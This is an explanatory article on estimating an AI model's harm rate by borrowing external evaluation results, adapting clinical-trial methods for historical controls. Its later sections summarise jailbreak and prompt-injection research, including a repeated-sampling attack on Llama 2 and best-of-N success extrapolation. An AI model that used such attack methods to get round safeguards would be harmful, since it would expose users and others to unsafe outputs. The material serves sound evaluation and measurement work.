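# Borrowing external evaluation results to estimate a model's rate of harmful behaviour

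## What borrowing means and when an evaluator would want it

In a safety evaluation, evaluators usually send an AI model a set of prompts and calculate the share of its responses that are judged harmful. That share is an estimate of the model's harm rate, the probability that it gives a harmful response to a prompt from a target distribution (such as the requests that users send to a medical chatbot), under stated conditions and a stated definition of harm. The internal evaluation is the evaluator's own test, built to measure that rate. The judge is the person, model or rule that decides whether a response counts as harmful, together with its rubric and threshold.

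Internal evaluations are often small, which makes their estimates imprecise. Meanwhile, external results accumulate from public benchmarks, red-team exercises (organised attempts to provoke bad behaviour), other laboratories and tests of earlier model versions. Borrowing means using these external results, in whole or in part, to estimate the internal harm rate. Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem since the 1970s and developed most of the available methods.

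Suppose an evaluator runs 100 internal prompts and finds 5 harmful responses. The estimated harm rate is 5%, with an exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval from 1.6% to 11.3%. A true rate below 1.6% would produce five or more harmful responses in 100 less than 2.5% of the time, and a true rate above 11.3% would produce five or fewer less than 2.5% of the time. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), a study of out-of-bounds behaviour in language models, also reports its rates with this type of interval. If the developer has promised to hold back any model with a harm rate above 8%, the interval is too wide to show whether this model is under the limit, because a model with a true rate of 9% would still produce five or fewer harmful responses in 100 about one time in ten.

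Now suppose the evaluator also has 1,000 external results, of which 50 are harmful, again 5%. Pooling the two sets gives 55 harmful responses in 1,100 and narrows the interval from 9.6 percentage points to 2.7, without the evaluator running any new prompts. The interval now runs from 3.8% to 6.5%, well below the 8% limit.

However, this calculation treats the external results as if they were 1,000 more internal ones. If the true internal rate is 9% and the external prompts were easier, the narrow interval excludes the true rate, while the wide one included it. The 5% rate in both samples is only weak evidence that the true rates match, since 100 internal prompts could have produced it by chance.

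### Fifty years of borrowed patients

The idea of borrowing comes from drug trials. A randomised trial randomly assigns patients to a new treatment or to a control arm, which gets a placebo or the usual care. Control patients are slow and expensive to recruit, and there may not be enough of them if the disease is rare. But earlier trials have often kept records of other patients who received the same usual care, and researchers can add these records to the current control arm. *Improving randomized controlled trial analysis via data-adaptive borrowing* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces this practice to a 1976 paper by the statistician Stuart Pocock.

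Pocock required the earlier study to have the same investigators, similar patients and roughly the same dates. Hatswell, Freemantle and colleagues (2020), in *Summarising salient information on historical controls*, remark that real data only occasionally meet these conditions. Pocock also asked how many additional patients the old data were equivalent to, a question that *A novel equivalence probability weighted power prior for using historical control data* lists among five in the 1976 paper. The counterpart for an evaluator is the effective number of borrowed prompts, which is the number of extra internal prompts that would have improved the estimate as much as the borrowing did. Pooling in the example treats this number as 1,000, but the real number may be far smaller, and it is negative if borrowing makes the estimate worse.

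Trials that add external patients to their own control arm in this way are now called hybrid controlled trials. *Externally Controlled Trials* (Zhu, Izem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them from single-arm trials, in which every enrolled patient gets the new drug and all the controls are external. A hybrid trial keeps some randomised controls, so its statisticians can compare the external controls with them and detect a mismatch. An evaluator with 100 internal prompts can likewise check external results against their own, which is impossible for an evaluator who has no internal prompts and quotes a benchmark score as the model's harm rate.

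Researchers have distrusted this method for about as long as it has existed. *Management of trials in the development of cancer chemotherapy*, from 1978, objects that choosing comparable controls from old records almost requires knowing in advance everything that determines how patients respond, while researchers keep finding new factors. Peto and Pike, in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, accepted that historical controls might be adequate if a treatment cured almost everyone who would otherwise have died. They also saw a more modest use for old records: if the controls in a randomised trial fare much worse than earlier series would suggest, a significant result in that trial is probably a fluke. An evaluator can make the same kind of check without pooling any data. If an internal evaluation gives a rate of 5% and every similar benchmark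 gives 0.5%, that is a good reason to reread the transcripts.

Regulators have been wary for reasons that carry over to AI rather well. In FDA's *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency warns companies that in many situations an external control is unlikely to show credibly that a drug works, and that bias from unmeasured differences between the groups cannot be eliminated. Gao and colleagues list five concerns from FDA guidance:

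- selection bias, where the outside patients differ in recorded ways;
- unmeasured confounding, where they differ in ways nobody recorded;
- lack of concurrency, because the data come from another period;
- poor data quality;
- doubts about whether the outcome measures the same thing.

Ghadessi, Tang and colleagues (2020) explain in *A roadmap to using historical controls in clinical trials* that international guidance accepts external controls only in exceptional cases. The effect should be dramatic, the course of the disease predictable and the endpoint objective. A judge's opinion of a chatbot's reply is a much less objective endpoint than death.

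Jahanshahi, Gregg and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of External Controls in FDA Regulatory Decision Making*, found 45 exceptional cases between 2000 and 2019, in selected fields outside cancer, where an FDA approval relied on external controls. Of these, 87% used an objective endpoint, and at least three were hybrids. For the epilepsy drug Lamictal XR, the company compared 223 patients with the control arms of eight earlier trials of similar design. FDA staff went through Pocock's criteria in front of an advisory committee, which accepted the approach by 14 votes to none.

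Defitelio, a drug for a liver complication of stem-cell transplants, is a less reassuring example. Its historical control group shrank from 6,867 patients to 123 and then to 32. The last cut came after an interim analysis, because patients in the larger group had survived more often than the published literature suggested they would. There may have been good medical reasons for that cut. The FDA approved the drug on the evidence as a whole, though its reviewers noted the small control group and the risk of a false positive. A developer who trims an external set of evaluation results after seeing its harm rate would be doing much the same thing, and outsiders would be right to ask about it.

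The FDA has since become more specific about how to borrow. Its *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), also a draft, describes a late-stage trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infection, whose main analysis formally included data from an earlier trial of the same product. Companies that want to do the same must justify the relevance of the earlier data and specify their method in advance. The EU is further behind. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper on the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) states that the EU has no specific guidance on external controls. The agency plans to have some by mid-2027 but leaves hybrid trials to other documents.

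### From patients to prompts

Most parts of a trial have a fairly obvious counterpart in an evaluation.

| Drug trial | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Patient | A prompt and the response to it |
| Age, disease stage and other baseline facts | Covariates: recorded features such as harm category, language, length, number of turns or attack type |
| Outcome | The judge's verdict, harmful or not |
| Trial population | The target distribution of prompts |
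| Control arm | The baseline model in a comparison, or the single rate under measurement |
| External control patient | An external result |

The control arm is harder to match to a model evaluation than the other parts of a clinical trial. When an evaluator compares a new model with an older one, the older model corresponds to usual care, and external results about it are likely to be plentiful because people have had longer to test it. Often, though, the evaluator wants only one model's harm rate. In that case there is no treatment effect to estimate, and only the part of the trial methods that deals with the control arm's average outcome applies.

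Randomisation also has a counterpart in random sampling. If the evaluator draws the 100 internal prompts at random from the target distribution, the internal estimate is unbiased without external data, so the evaluator can use it to check the external results and any estimate that borrows from them. It is a less reliable check if colleagues wrote the prompts by hand to be interesting, because the internal estimate is then slightly biased even before any borrowing.

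### Exchangeability

Using external results in place of internal ones relies on an assumption called exchangeability. In its simplest form, without covariates, the assumption is that internal and external results have the same expected outcome. The rate difference δ, the external harm rate minus the internal one, is then zero, as pooling assumes.

A weaker version compares like with like: for prompts with the same recorded features, internal and external results have the same expected outcome. Write Y = 1 when the judge marks a response as harmful and Y = 0 otherwise, X for the covariates, and S for the source, with 1 for internal and 0 for external. The assumption is

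$$E[Y \mid X = x,\ S = 1] = E[Y \mid X = x,\ S = 0]$$

for every combination of features x that turns up in both sources. Zhu and colleagues give the same condition for control patients and call it conditional mean exchangeability. They point out that it asks for less than identical distributions of outcomes, but with a yes-or-no verdict the two requirements coincide, because the mean fixes the whole distribution.

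FDA statisticians explain, roughly, that outcomes are exchangeable if seeing them without their labels doesn't help someone guess the labels. For an evaluator, the outcomes might be verdicts on two-turn Spanish prompts about weapons, with each verdict's source as its label. If a "harmful" verdict makes an external source more likely, the exchangeability assumption fails for those prompts.

Some authors use "exchangeable" more loosely. Hatswell and colleagues call studies exchangeable when they form a random sample from a population of studies, which allows their underlying rates to differ, whereas the formula above requires the rates to be equal.

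Suppose that in both sources the model responds harmfully to 2% of single-turn prompts and 8% of multi-turn ones. The external set has 500 of each, which yields 10 + 40 = 50 harmful results, or 5%. But three quarters of the target distribution is multi-turn, so the internal harm rate is 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 8% = 6.5%. Simple exchangeability therefore fails, with δ = −1.5 percentage points. Conditional exchangeability still holds because the rates match within each prompt type, so an evaluator who knows the number of turns for each external result can reweight the set and recover 6.5%. Zhu and colleagues call this sort of mismatch covariate shift.

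If the internal judge is also stricter, marking 12% of multi-turn responses as harmful where the external judge marked 8%, the internal rate becomes 9.5%. Reweighting still gives 6.5%, and no recorded feature of the prompts reveals the gap. This problem is called outcome drift, and it is the harder one to deal with. Finding five harmful responses in 100 would be compatible with a rate of either 6.5% or 9.5%.

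In medicine, the assumption doesn't hold often enough to rely on. In *Adaptive Data-Borrowing for Improving Treatment Effect Estimation using External Controls*, Yang, Li and Wu (2025) observe that most methods for external controls depend on it. They consider it usually implausible, partly because external sets tend to be much larger and more mixed than the trial. Most public collections of harmful prompts are also large and mixed.

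### What the external results might be

"1,000 external results" can mean different things. The results may come from the same model on other prompts, as when an outside group has run a public jailbreak benchmark (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) on the model under test. Both sources then test the same model, but the evaluator has to consider differences in the prompts, the test conditions and the judge. Covariates are most useful in this case.

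The external results may instead come from the same prompts run on another model version. This is riskier, even though the identical mix of prompts makes it look like a closer match. If the judge and the conditions have also stayed the same, δ is due entirely to the change in the model, which is probably why the new evaluation was commissioned. A developer who has just retrained a model to refuse more or fewer requests expects the old rate to be wrong, and adjusting for covariates of the prompts can't correct for the change in the model.

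A published total, such as "50 of 1,000", is the least informative kind of external result because, without individual results, the evaluator can do little more than compare overall rates. FDA reviewers typically want patient-level data for this reason, and the agency's 2023 draft guidance left summary-level estimates out of its scope. Totals can still be enough when the difference is very large. Jahanshahi and colleagues describe how Novoeight, a haemophilia drug, was approved for preventive use based on a comparison with nine published studies. The historical patients, who were treated only when they bled, had 22 bleeds per patient per year, compared with 6.9 for patients on the drug. An evaluator trying to distinguish a 5% rate of harmful behaviour from an 8% rate has a much smaller difference to detect.

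### Why not just run the prompts again?

An evaluator can run the 1,000 external prompts on the target model and score the responses with the internal judge, whereas a trial statistician cannot treat past patients again. Rerunning the prompts removes any difference in model version, test conditions or judging, and leaves only the difference in the mix of prompts. Better still, the evaluator can draw 1,000 new prompts from the target distribution, which removes that difference too and makes borrowing unnecessary.

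For short text prompts with an automated judge, this objection seems correct. Running the evaluation costs little and gives a better result than any borrowing method could, so an evaluator would do better to borrow only the prompts, if they are good. The case for borrowing outcomes therefore depends on evaluations that are expensive or impossible to repeat.

Long agent tasks are the clearest example. The model works with tools for hours through a scaffold (software that splits tasks, adds instructions or gives the model tools), and someone then has to judge a very long log. Suppose a run costs $30 in computing and takes twenty minutes to review. A thousand runs would cost $30,000 and take more than 300 hours to review, so a small team may well stop at 100.

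At half an hour per attempt, 1,000 human red-teaming attempts take 500 hours of skilled work. Replaying old transcripts is a poor substitute, because the red-teamer wrote each follow-up in response to the original model's last reply. The target model will reply differently, so by the second turn the stored attack no longer fits the conversation.

Sometimes an evaluator cannot get more data even with more money. An outside laboratory may release only scores and keep its prompts private so that developers cannot train on them. Unless the laboratory agrees to test the target model, the evaluator has only the published total. And once a developer has withdrawn a model completely, nobody can run new tests on it. If that model is the baseline in a comparison, the evaluator, much like the trial statistician, has only the old results to work with.

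Even in these cases, a partial rerun is often feasible and worth doing first, though it won't settle much alone. Rerunning fifty external tasks at a 5% harm rate yields two or three harmful responses, which is enough to reveal a large mismatch but not a moderate one.

### What AI evaluators have done so far

As of December 2026, no published AI safety evaluation appears to have used adaptive borrowing, in which the weight given to external results depends partly on how much they differ from the evaluator's own. The evidence that such methods work comes from clinical data and simulations.

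Work on measuring capability and reliability uses related methods. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) fits a model that shares information among a benchmark's tasks, which makes the estimate for a task with few questions more stable. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a similar method, HiBayES, among the baselines in its synthetic tests. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) links nine agent benchmarks through the models and scaffolds they have in common. It cautions that where two groups of results share nothing, the statistical model can still produce an estimate, but the data cannot support it. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a prior (the distribution that represents beliefs before seeing the data) that treats all rates as equally likely.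 It suggests priors from past runs as future work and warns that choosing them carelessly could introduce hidden bias.

The nearest case is *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), which predicts how often a system will succeed on a new benchmark from public results and a few observed outcomes. The paper uses the public results, which include millions of responses, to set a starting estimate. It gives that estimate the weight of only two observations, so that a little evidence from the new benchmark can overturn it. Under the same rule, the evaluator with 100 internal prompts would in effect have 102, compared with 1,100 under pooling.

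## Stating exactly which rate is being estimated

External results can improve an internal estimate only if both have the same estimand. The estimand is the exact quantity an evaluator wants to know, as opposed to the number the evaluation produces. Evaluators have to compare estimands before they run any statistics, because results with different estimands can look compatible.

Suppose the internal evaluator gave the model one try at each of 100 prompts and got 5 harmful responses. The external laboratory gave it ten tries at each of 1,000 prompts, counted a prompt as harmful if any of the ten responses was, and recorded 50 harmful prompts. Both rates are 5%, so a method that borrows more when the rates agree would borrow nearly all of the external data. But the laboratory might have found a rate of only 0.5% with one try per prompt. The external prompts would then be about ten times less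 likely to produce harm than the internal ones, and the matching percentages would be a coincidence. No test on the two totals could detect this, so someone has to find out how the laboratory counted.

### The parts of a rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. An attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests for which a tester got the model to comply. They break the quantity behind such a rate into four parts:

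- the success criteria, which define the responses that count as undesirable for a given request;
- the goal distribution, which is the population of harmful requests that the test prompts represent;
- the conditions, which include the tester's resources and information and the limits on the attack;
- the aggregation, which is the rule for turning several attempts at one request into a single success or failure.

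The paper then sets two requirements for comparing reported rates. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately. Validity can fail even when the comparison is coherent. Testers rely on a judge to apply the success criteria, and the judge makes mistakes. They also test only a finite set of prompts, which may be a poor sample of the goal distribution.

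Their medical comparison shows why coherence comes first. If researchers compared three-year survival under the usual treatment with two-year survival under a new one, nobody would accept the result as evidence for the new treatment. Adding patients would make the result more precise, but it would still compare survival over different periods.

An evaluator can compare a new model's harm rate with its predecessor's if the criteria, goals, conditions and aggregation match, but can't simply pool the two rates. For borrowing, the list must therefore also include the model, and coherence must mean that both results estimate the same quantity or that the evaluator can convert one into the other.

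A model's rate of harmful behaviour can depend on its safeguards, its system prompt and the setting in which it is tested, so the model's name alone does not identify the rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical weights and different safeguards. Anthropic reported single-turn and multi-turn results separately, and found that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported on tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, against prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material that a model works on). The attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a system that operates a graphical interface, with no safeguards in place, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An external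 set labelled "Opus 4.6, prompt injection" could contain either result.

### One success in 392 samples

Aggregation is easy to overlook because authors often don't report it. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that definitions of attack success rates were often ambiguous and that the published code often omitted the calculation.

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of getting a chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests. Huang's team reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for an established one. The established method searched for text to add to each request, and the testers judged one response. Huang's method varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The team drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or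 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising of these, and the attack counted as a success if the judge marked that response as harmful.

0.89 is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while 0.31 is the share for which a single response was harmful. The scoring model sometimes picks the wrong response, but in a rerun these errors lowered the rate only modestly. A request with a 1% chance of success per response would produce at least one success in 392 about 98% of the time. Huang's method may still be the better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would also count the rival method as successful if any of 392 versions of the added text from its search succeeded.

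They also tested how much of the gain came from repetition. They drew 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. For the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest levels of randomness. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as randomness increased.

With more randomness, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, and the average hardly changed. But if a request's chance of success rises from 0% to 2% per response, its chance of succeeding at least once in 49 responses rises from 0% to 63%.

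In another test, they sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to the smaller Llama 2 chat model. The requests came from a study by Junjie Chu and colleagues. They sent each one 50 times at a very high randomness setting, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attack methods in Chu's study had reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The judges differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but simple repetition evidently accounts for many of the successes.

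### From one attempt to many

The arithmetic is short. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a given prompt produces a harmful response, and suppose that attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so K attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, start from the same formula and average it over the prompts. The result is the best-of-K rate, the expected share of prompts that give at least one harmful response in K attempts:

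$$R_K = E\left[1-(1-p)^K\right].$$

The internal evaluation's harm rate is the case K = 1, where each prompt gets one attempt, so it equals the average of p, the chance that a single attempt produces harmful behaviour. A developer's promise to keep the harm rate under 8% is incomplete unless the developer also states K. If every prompt has a 5% chance of producing harmful behaviour on each attempt, the model meets the limit with one attempt per prompt but exceeds it with two, because the chance of at least one harmful response rises to 9.75%.

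Converting a best-of-K rate back to a single-attempt rate is harder, because the average of 1 − (1 − p)^K depends on how p varies between prompts. All three prompt sets below have a single-attempt rate of 5%.

| Chance of harm per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every prompt | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| 50% for one prompt in ten, 0% for the rest | 5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
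| 100% for one prompt in twenty, 0% for the rest | 5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Repetition helps most when all prompts have the same chance, and it does nothing when each prompt either always works or never does. These two extremes give limits for the single-attempt rate when an evaluator knows only R and K:

$$1-(1-R)^{1/K}\ \le\ E[p]\ \le\ R.$$

The external laboratory's 5% is the rate of at least one success in ten tries, so its single-attempt rate is between 0.5% and 5%. Huang's 89% is the same measure over 392 tries. If each request had the same chance of success under all 49 settings, the single-attempt rate is between 0.6% and 89%. The rival method's 31% falls inside that range, so the published figures don't show which method works better per attempt.

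Assuming that every case has the same chance of success can make the estimated single-attempt rate far too low. In the graphical-interface test that VentureBeat described, the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. An evaluator who knew only this figure and made that assumption would calculate a single-attempt rate of 0.8%. The measured rate was 17.8%, more than twenty times as high, so the error could make a dangerous system look safe.

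Which of two rates is higher can also depend on the number of attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The attack that was weaker on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

### What attempt-level records can recover

The conversion is easy if the laboratory kept the result of every attempt. The evaluator can calculate the share of harmful responses for each prompt, then average those shares to get the single-attempt rate. If the testers stopped at the first success, the single-attempt rate is the share of prompts that succeeded on the first attempt.

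An evaluator may instead want a best-of-K rate, for example because attackers can automate their retries. If the laboratory logged b attempts at a prompt, s of them harmful, and b is at least K, there is an exact formula that needs no assumption about the spread of p:

$$1-\binom{b-s}{K}\Big/\binom{b}{K}.$$

This is the chance that K attempts picked at random from the log include at least one success. With 2 successes in 50 attempts and K = 10, it is 36%. The evaluator averages these values over the prompts. Kazdan and colleagues point out that their approach assumes fresh, independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, which excludes attacks that adapt to earlier failures. For example, if a human red-teamer rewrites a prompt after each refusal, the tenth attempt has a different chance of success from the first.

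When K is larger than the number of logged attempts, the evaluator has to extrapolate. Using each prompt's observed success rate as p in 1 − (1 − p)^K gives badly wrong estimates for hard prompts. A prompt with a true success rate of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The formula then gives an estimate of zero for any K, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 99%.

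Feng and colleagues deal with this by estimating the whole spread of p at once. Their method, SABER, assumes that the per-prompt probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1, and fits it to the counts of successes. For large numbers of attempts, the share of prompts without any success then shrinks in a simple way:

$$1-R_N \approx (1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

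Here n is the number of attempts already made, N is the target number and α is a fitted parameter. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, α was 0.37, so ten times as many attempts would leave 43% of the previously unbroken prompts unbroken.

The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. Feng and colleagues made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then predicted the best-of-1,000 rate from samples of 100. SABER's mean error over the 12 combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. In one combination, SABER predicted the best-of-50 rate to within 0.25 points from ten attempts per request, while the obvious approach was off by almost 23 points.

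These are good results for a narrow test. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit check in 9 of the 12 combinations, and the largest error was about 6 points. But SABER tends to predict too low a rate, so a safety claim based on it could understate the risk.

The errors of SABER's Beta model grow as it extrapolates further. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) fitted several models to at most 100 attempts per prompt and predicted the share of prompts still unbroken after up to 10,000. On a logarithmic scale, the Beta model was off by 0.10 to 0.29, so its predicted share was wrong by a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. A plain power law was off by 0.15 to 1.30, or a factor of up to 20, and Biroli's own model by only 0.02 to 0.09. The Beta model implies an exponent that settles at a fixed value for large numbers of attempts, but in these experiments the exponent kept drifting upwards. The evidence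 comes from two small open-weight models, so it doesn't settle which formula to prefer for a large commercial one, but it does suggest caution about predicting a hundred times beyond the data.

All of these methods need counts for individual prompts, so none can start from a published average. An evaluator also can't take α from an external set and apply it to the internal prompts without further evidence. Feng and colleagues describe their fitted parameters as properties of the chosen requests under a particular attack, target and judge, and the parameters may change if the requests do.

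### "Harmful" prompts that are not harmful

Two results aggregated in the same way may still fail the validity requirement. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues, ten for each of 16 categories, were supposed to break the usage policies of major AI providers. Without any attack, models complied with 31% to 52% of them overall and 80% to 94% in some categories, so either the models were remarkably unsafe or something was wrong with the requests.

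Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless. One in the adult-content category asked for tips on using dating apps. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. A common fault was that the request asked whether the model could do something forbidden rather than asking it to do so. When asked whether it could produce a large number of campaign posts, Llama 3 requested more details.

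This was one team's reading of ten requests, and a stricter reader might count most of the borderline cases as violations. Depending on the reader, between one and eight of the ten requests test what the category is meant to test, which is a very wide range for a set that other people might borrow.

The effect on a harm rate can be large. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 external prompts are harmless, and the model answers all of them while the judge counts every answer as harmful. If the true rate on the other 800 is 5%, the laboratory reports 240 harmful results in 1,000, or 24%. The evaluator can fix this by removing the prompts that don't fit the internal definition of harm. They should do so before anyone looks at the outcomes, to avoid the kind of late trimming that made Defitelio's control group hard to trust.

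Using an identical test does not guarantee validity. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that developers include in a new model's training data. The procedure stays the same, but the score no longer measures what it did before. Conversely, tests of toxic speech in English and French need different prompts but can still measure the same thing if they share a definition of toxic speech.

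### The estimand form

Before looking at any external rate, the evaluator should fill in the form below once for the internal evaluation and then once for each external set.

| Line | What to record | How to repair a mismatch | When to exclude the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | The written definition of a harmful response, including borderline cases, and the judge who applies it | Judge the stored responses again under the internal definition | Definitions differ or are unknown, and nobody kept the responses |
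| Goals | The population that the prompts represent, and how the testers chose them | Remove prompts outside the internal definition and reweight the rest by their covariates | The prompts are secret, barely overlap with the internal ones, or are there only because they worked |
| Model and conditions | Version, safeguards, system prompt, randomness settings, number of turns, tools and scaffold | Keep only the matching runs, or rerun a sample to measure the difference | No runs match, and nobody can measure the difference |
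| Aggregation | Attempts per prompt, whether they were independent, and what counted as a success | Recalculate the rate from attempt-level records | Only a combined rate is available, and its K differs or is unknown |

The rule is strictest for success criteria and aggregation. If two sets of results differ in either, their outcomes mean different things, and the rate difference δ between them has no useful interpretation. The evaluator must then convert the external results or leave them out. If the sets differ only in goals, model or conditions, both rates still measure the same kind of harm, so δ is meaningful and the evaluator can try to estimate it. The external results may still be candidates for borrowing, but not for simple pooling.

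A blank line in the definition of a published rate counts as a mismatch. The rate's label isn't enough to fill in that line, because authors use the same label for different things. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" meant the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded in one paper, and the success rate of the single best attack in another. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the requests, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

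Some red-team exercises can't supply a goal distribution, because the testers were looking for any failure they could find. The estimate shouldn't include success rates from these exercises, but their transcripts are useful for writing new internal prompts.

The form leads the evaluator to ask the laboratory that made ten attempts per prompt for the result of each first attempt. If the laboratory can provide those 1,000 results, the aggregation matches and the set can go on to the remaining checks. If it has only the total of 50, the evaluator should leave the set out, even though its 5% rate is the same as the internal rate.

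## How pooling goes wrong when the rates differ

Suppose the laboratory supplies its 1,000 first attempts, and 50 of them are harmful. The external results now use the same definition of harm and number of attempts as the internal ones, but the two underlying rates can still differ. Whether pooling helps depends on how large that difference is compared with the random error in the two samples.

### Bias against variance

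Let θ be the true internal harm rate, so that the external rate is θ + δ. An evaluator who gives the external estimate a weight w between 0 and 1 calculates

$$\hat\theta_w=(1-w)\,\hat\theta_{int}+w\,\hat\theta_{ext}.$$

The internal estimate is right on average and the external one is off by δ, so the weighted average has a bias of wδ. If the samples are independent, its variance is (1 − w)²v_int + w²v_ext, where v_int and v_ext are the variances of the two estimates. For the share of harmful responses among n prompts, the variance is θ(1 − θ)/n. Mean squared error, the usual measure of total error, is squared bias plus variance:

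$$MSE(w)=w^2\delta^2+(1-w)^2v_{int}+w^2v_{ext}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

$$w^*=\frac{v_{int}}{v_{int}+v_{ext}+\delta^2}.$$

*Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) gives a more general version that also covers estimates with overlapping data. When δ is zero, the formula reduces to inverse-variance weighting, which gives more weight to more precise estimates. In the running example, this is the same as simple pooling, and the external results get 91% of the weight (1,000/1,100).

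Pooling keeps that weight whatever δ is. It lowers the variance from v_int to v_int·v_ext/(v_int + v_ext), a saving of w²(v_int + v_ext), and adds a squared bias of w²δ². Pooling therefore beats the internal estimate only if

$$\delta^2<v_{int}+v_{ext}.$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so pooling helps only when the true rates differ by less than one standard error of that difference. *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data* (Chen, Zhang and Ye, 2021) gives almost the same threshold for a small trial combined with a huge outside data set. The threshold there is one standard error of the trial's own estimate, because the outside data add hardly any variance.

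At a 5% rate, the standard errors are 2.18 percentage points for 100 internal prompts and 0.69 for 1,000 external ones. The standard error of the difference is 2.29 points, so pooling breaks even when the two rates differ by about 2.3 points. If the internal rate is 5%, pooling makes the estimate worse when the external rate is below 2.7% or above 7.3%.

The table below assumes that the estimates are normally distributed and that both variances stay at their values for a 5% rate. "Typical error" is the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points. It is 2.18 for the internal estimate alone.

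| Rate difference (points) | Best external weight | Typical error when pooled | Coverage of the pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 0.66 | 95% |
| 1 | 76% | 1.12 | 72% |
| 2 | 51% | 1.93 | 21% |
| 2.29 (break-even) | 45% | 2.18 | 11% |
| 3 | 33% | 2.81 | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 4.59 | 0% |

As the difference between the rates grows, the pooled interval becomes unreliable well before the pooled estimate does. With a difference of one point, pooling still halves the typical error, but the pooled interval misses the true rate 28% of the time. At break-even, where the pooled estimate is as accurate as the internal one, the interval misses the true rate 89% of the time. The interval extends only 1.3 points either side of the estimate, and its width accounts for random error but not for the difference between the rates. An evaluator who pools to get a shorter interval therefore needs a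 much closer match between the rates than one who only wants a more accurate estimate.

With a smaller weight on the external results, pooling still helps at larger differences between the rates, but it helps less if the rates match. Any fixed weight below 2w* gives a better estimate than the internal results alone, so an evaluator who gives the external results half the weight still benefits until the difference reaches 3.7 points.

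### Testing first, then pooling

An obvious safeguard is to run a significance test on the difference between the rates before pooling the samples. In this method, which statisticians call test-then-pool, the evaluator pools the samples if the difference is not significant and otherwise uses the internal results alone.

The test often misses differences large enough for pooling to do more harm than good. At the 5% level, it rejects equal rates when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, but pooling breaks even at a true difference of one standard error, which the test detects only 17% of the time. Larger samples don't raise that percentage, because the break-even difference shrinks in proportion to the standard error. For an 80% chance of detection, the true difference must be 2.8 standard errors, or 6.4 points in the running example. Detecting that example's break-even difference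 of 2.3 points as reliably would take about 2,500 internal prompts, and an evaluator with that many would have little reason to borrow external results.

| Rate difference (points) | Chance that the test detects it | Typical error of test-then-pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.28 |
| 1 | 7% | 1.60 |
| 2 | 14% | 2.24 |
| 3 | 26% | 2.83 |
| 5 | 59% | 3.33 |
| 10 | 99% | 2.27 |

Test-then-pool prevents the worst outcomes. When the rates differ by 10 points, its typical error is 2.27, compared with 9.11 for simple pooling. But it starts to do worse than the internal estimate at a difference of about 1.9 points, which is smaller than the difference at which simple pooling does. At a difference of around 5 points, its typical error is 1.5 times that of the internal estimate.

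Even when the rates are identical, the test raises the typical error from 0.66 to 1.28. It wrongly rejects equal rates in only 5% of samples, but the internal estimate tends to be furthest from the truth in those samples, and the evaluator then relies on it alone.

Pooling also makes the intervals unreliable. When the rates differ by 3 points, the test permits pooling 74% of the time, and the pooled interval then contains the true rate about 1% of the time. Even if the internal-only interval contained the true rate in every remaining case, overall coverage would be 27%.

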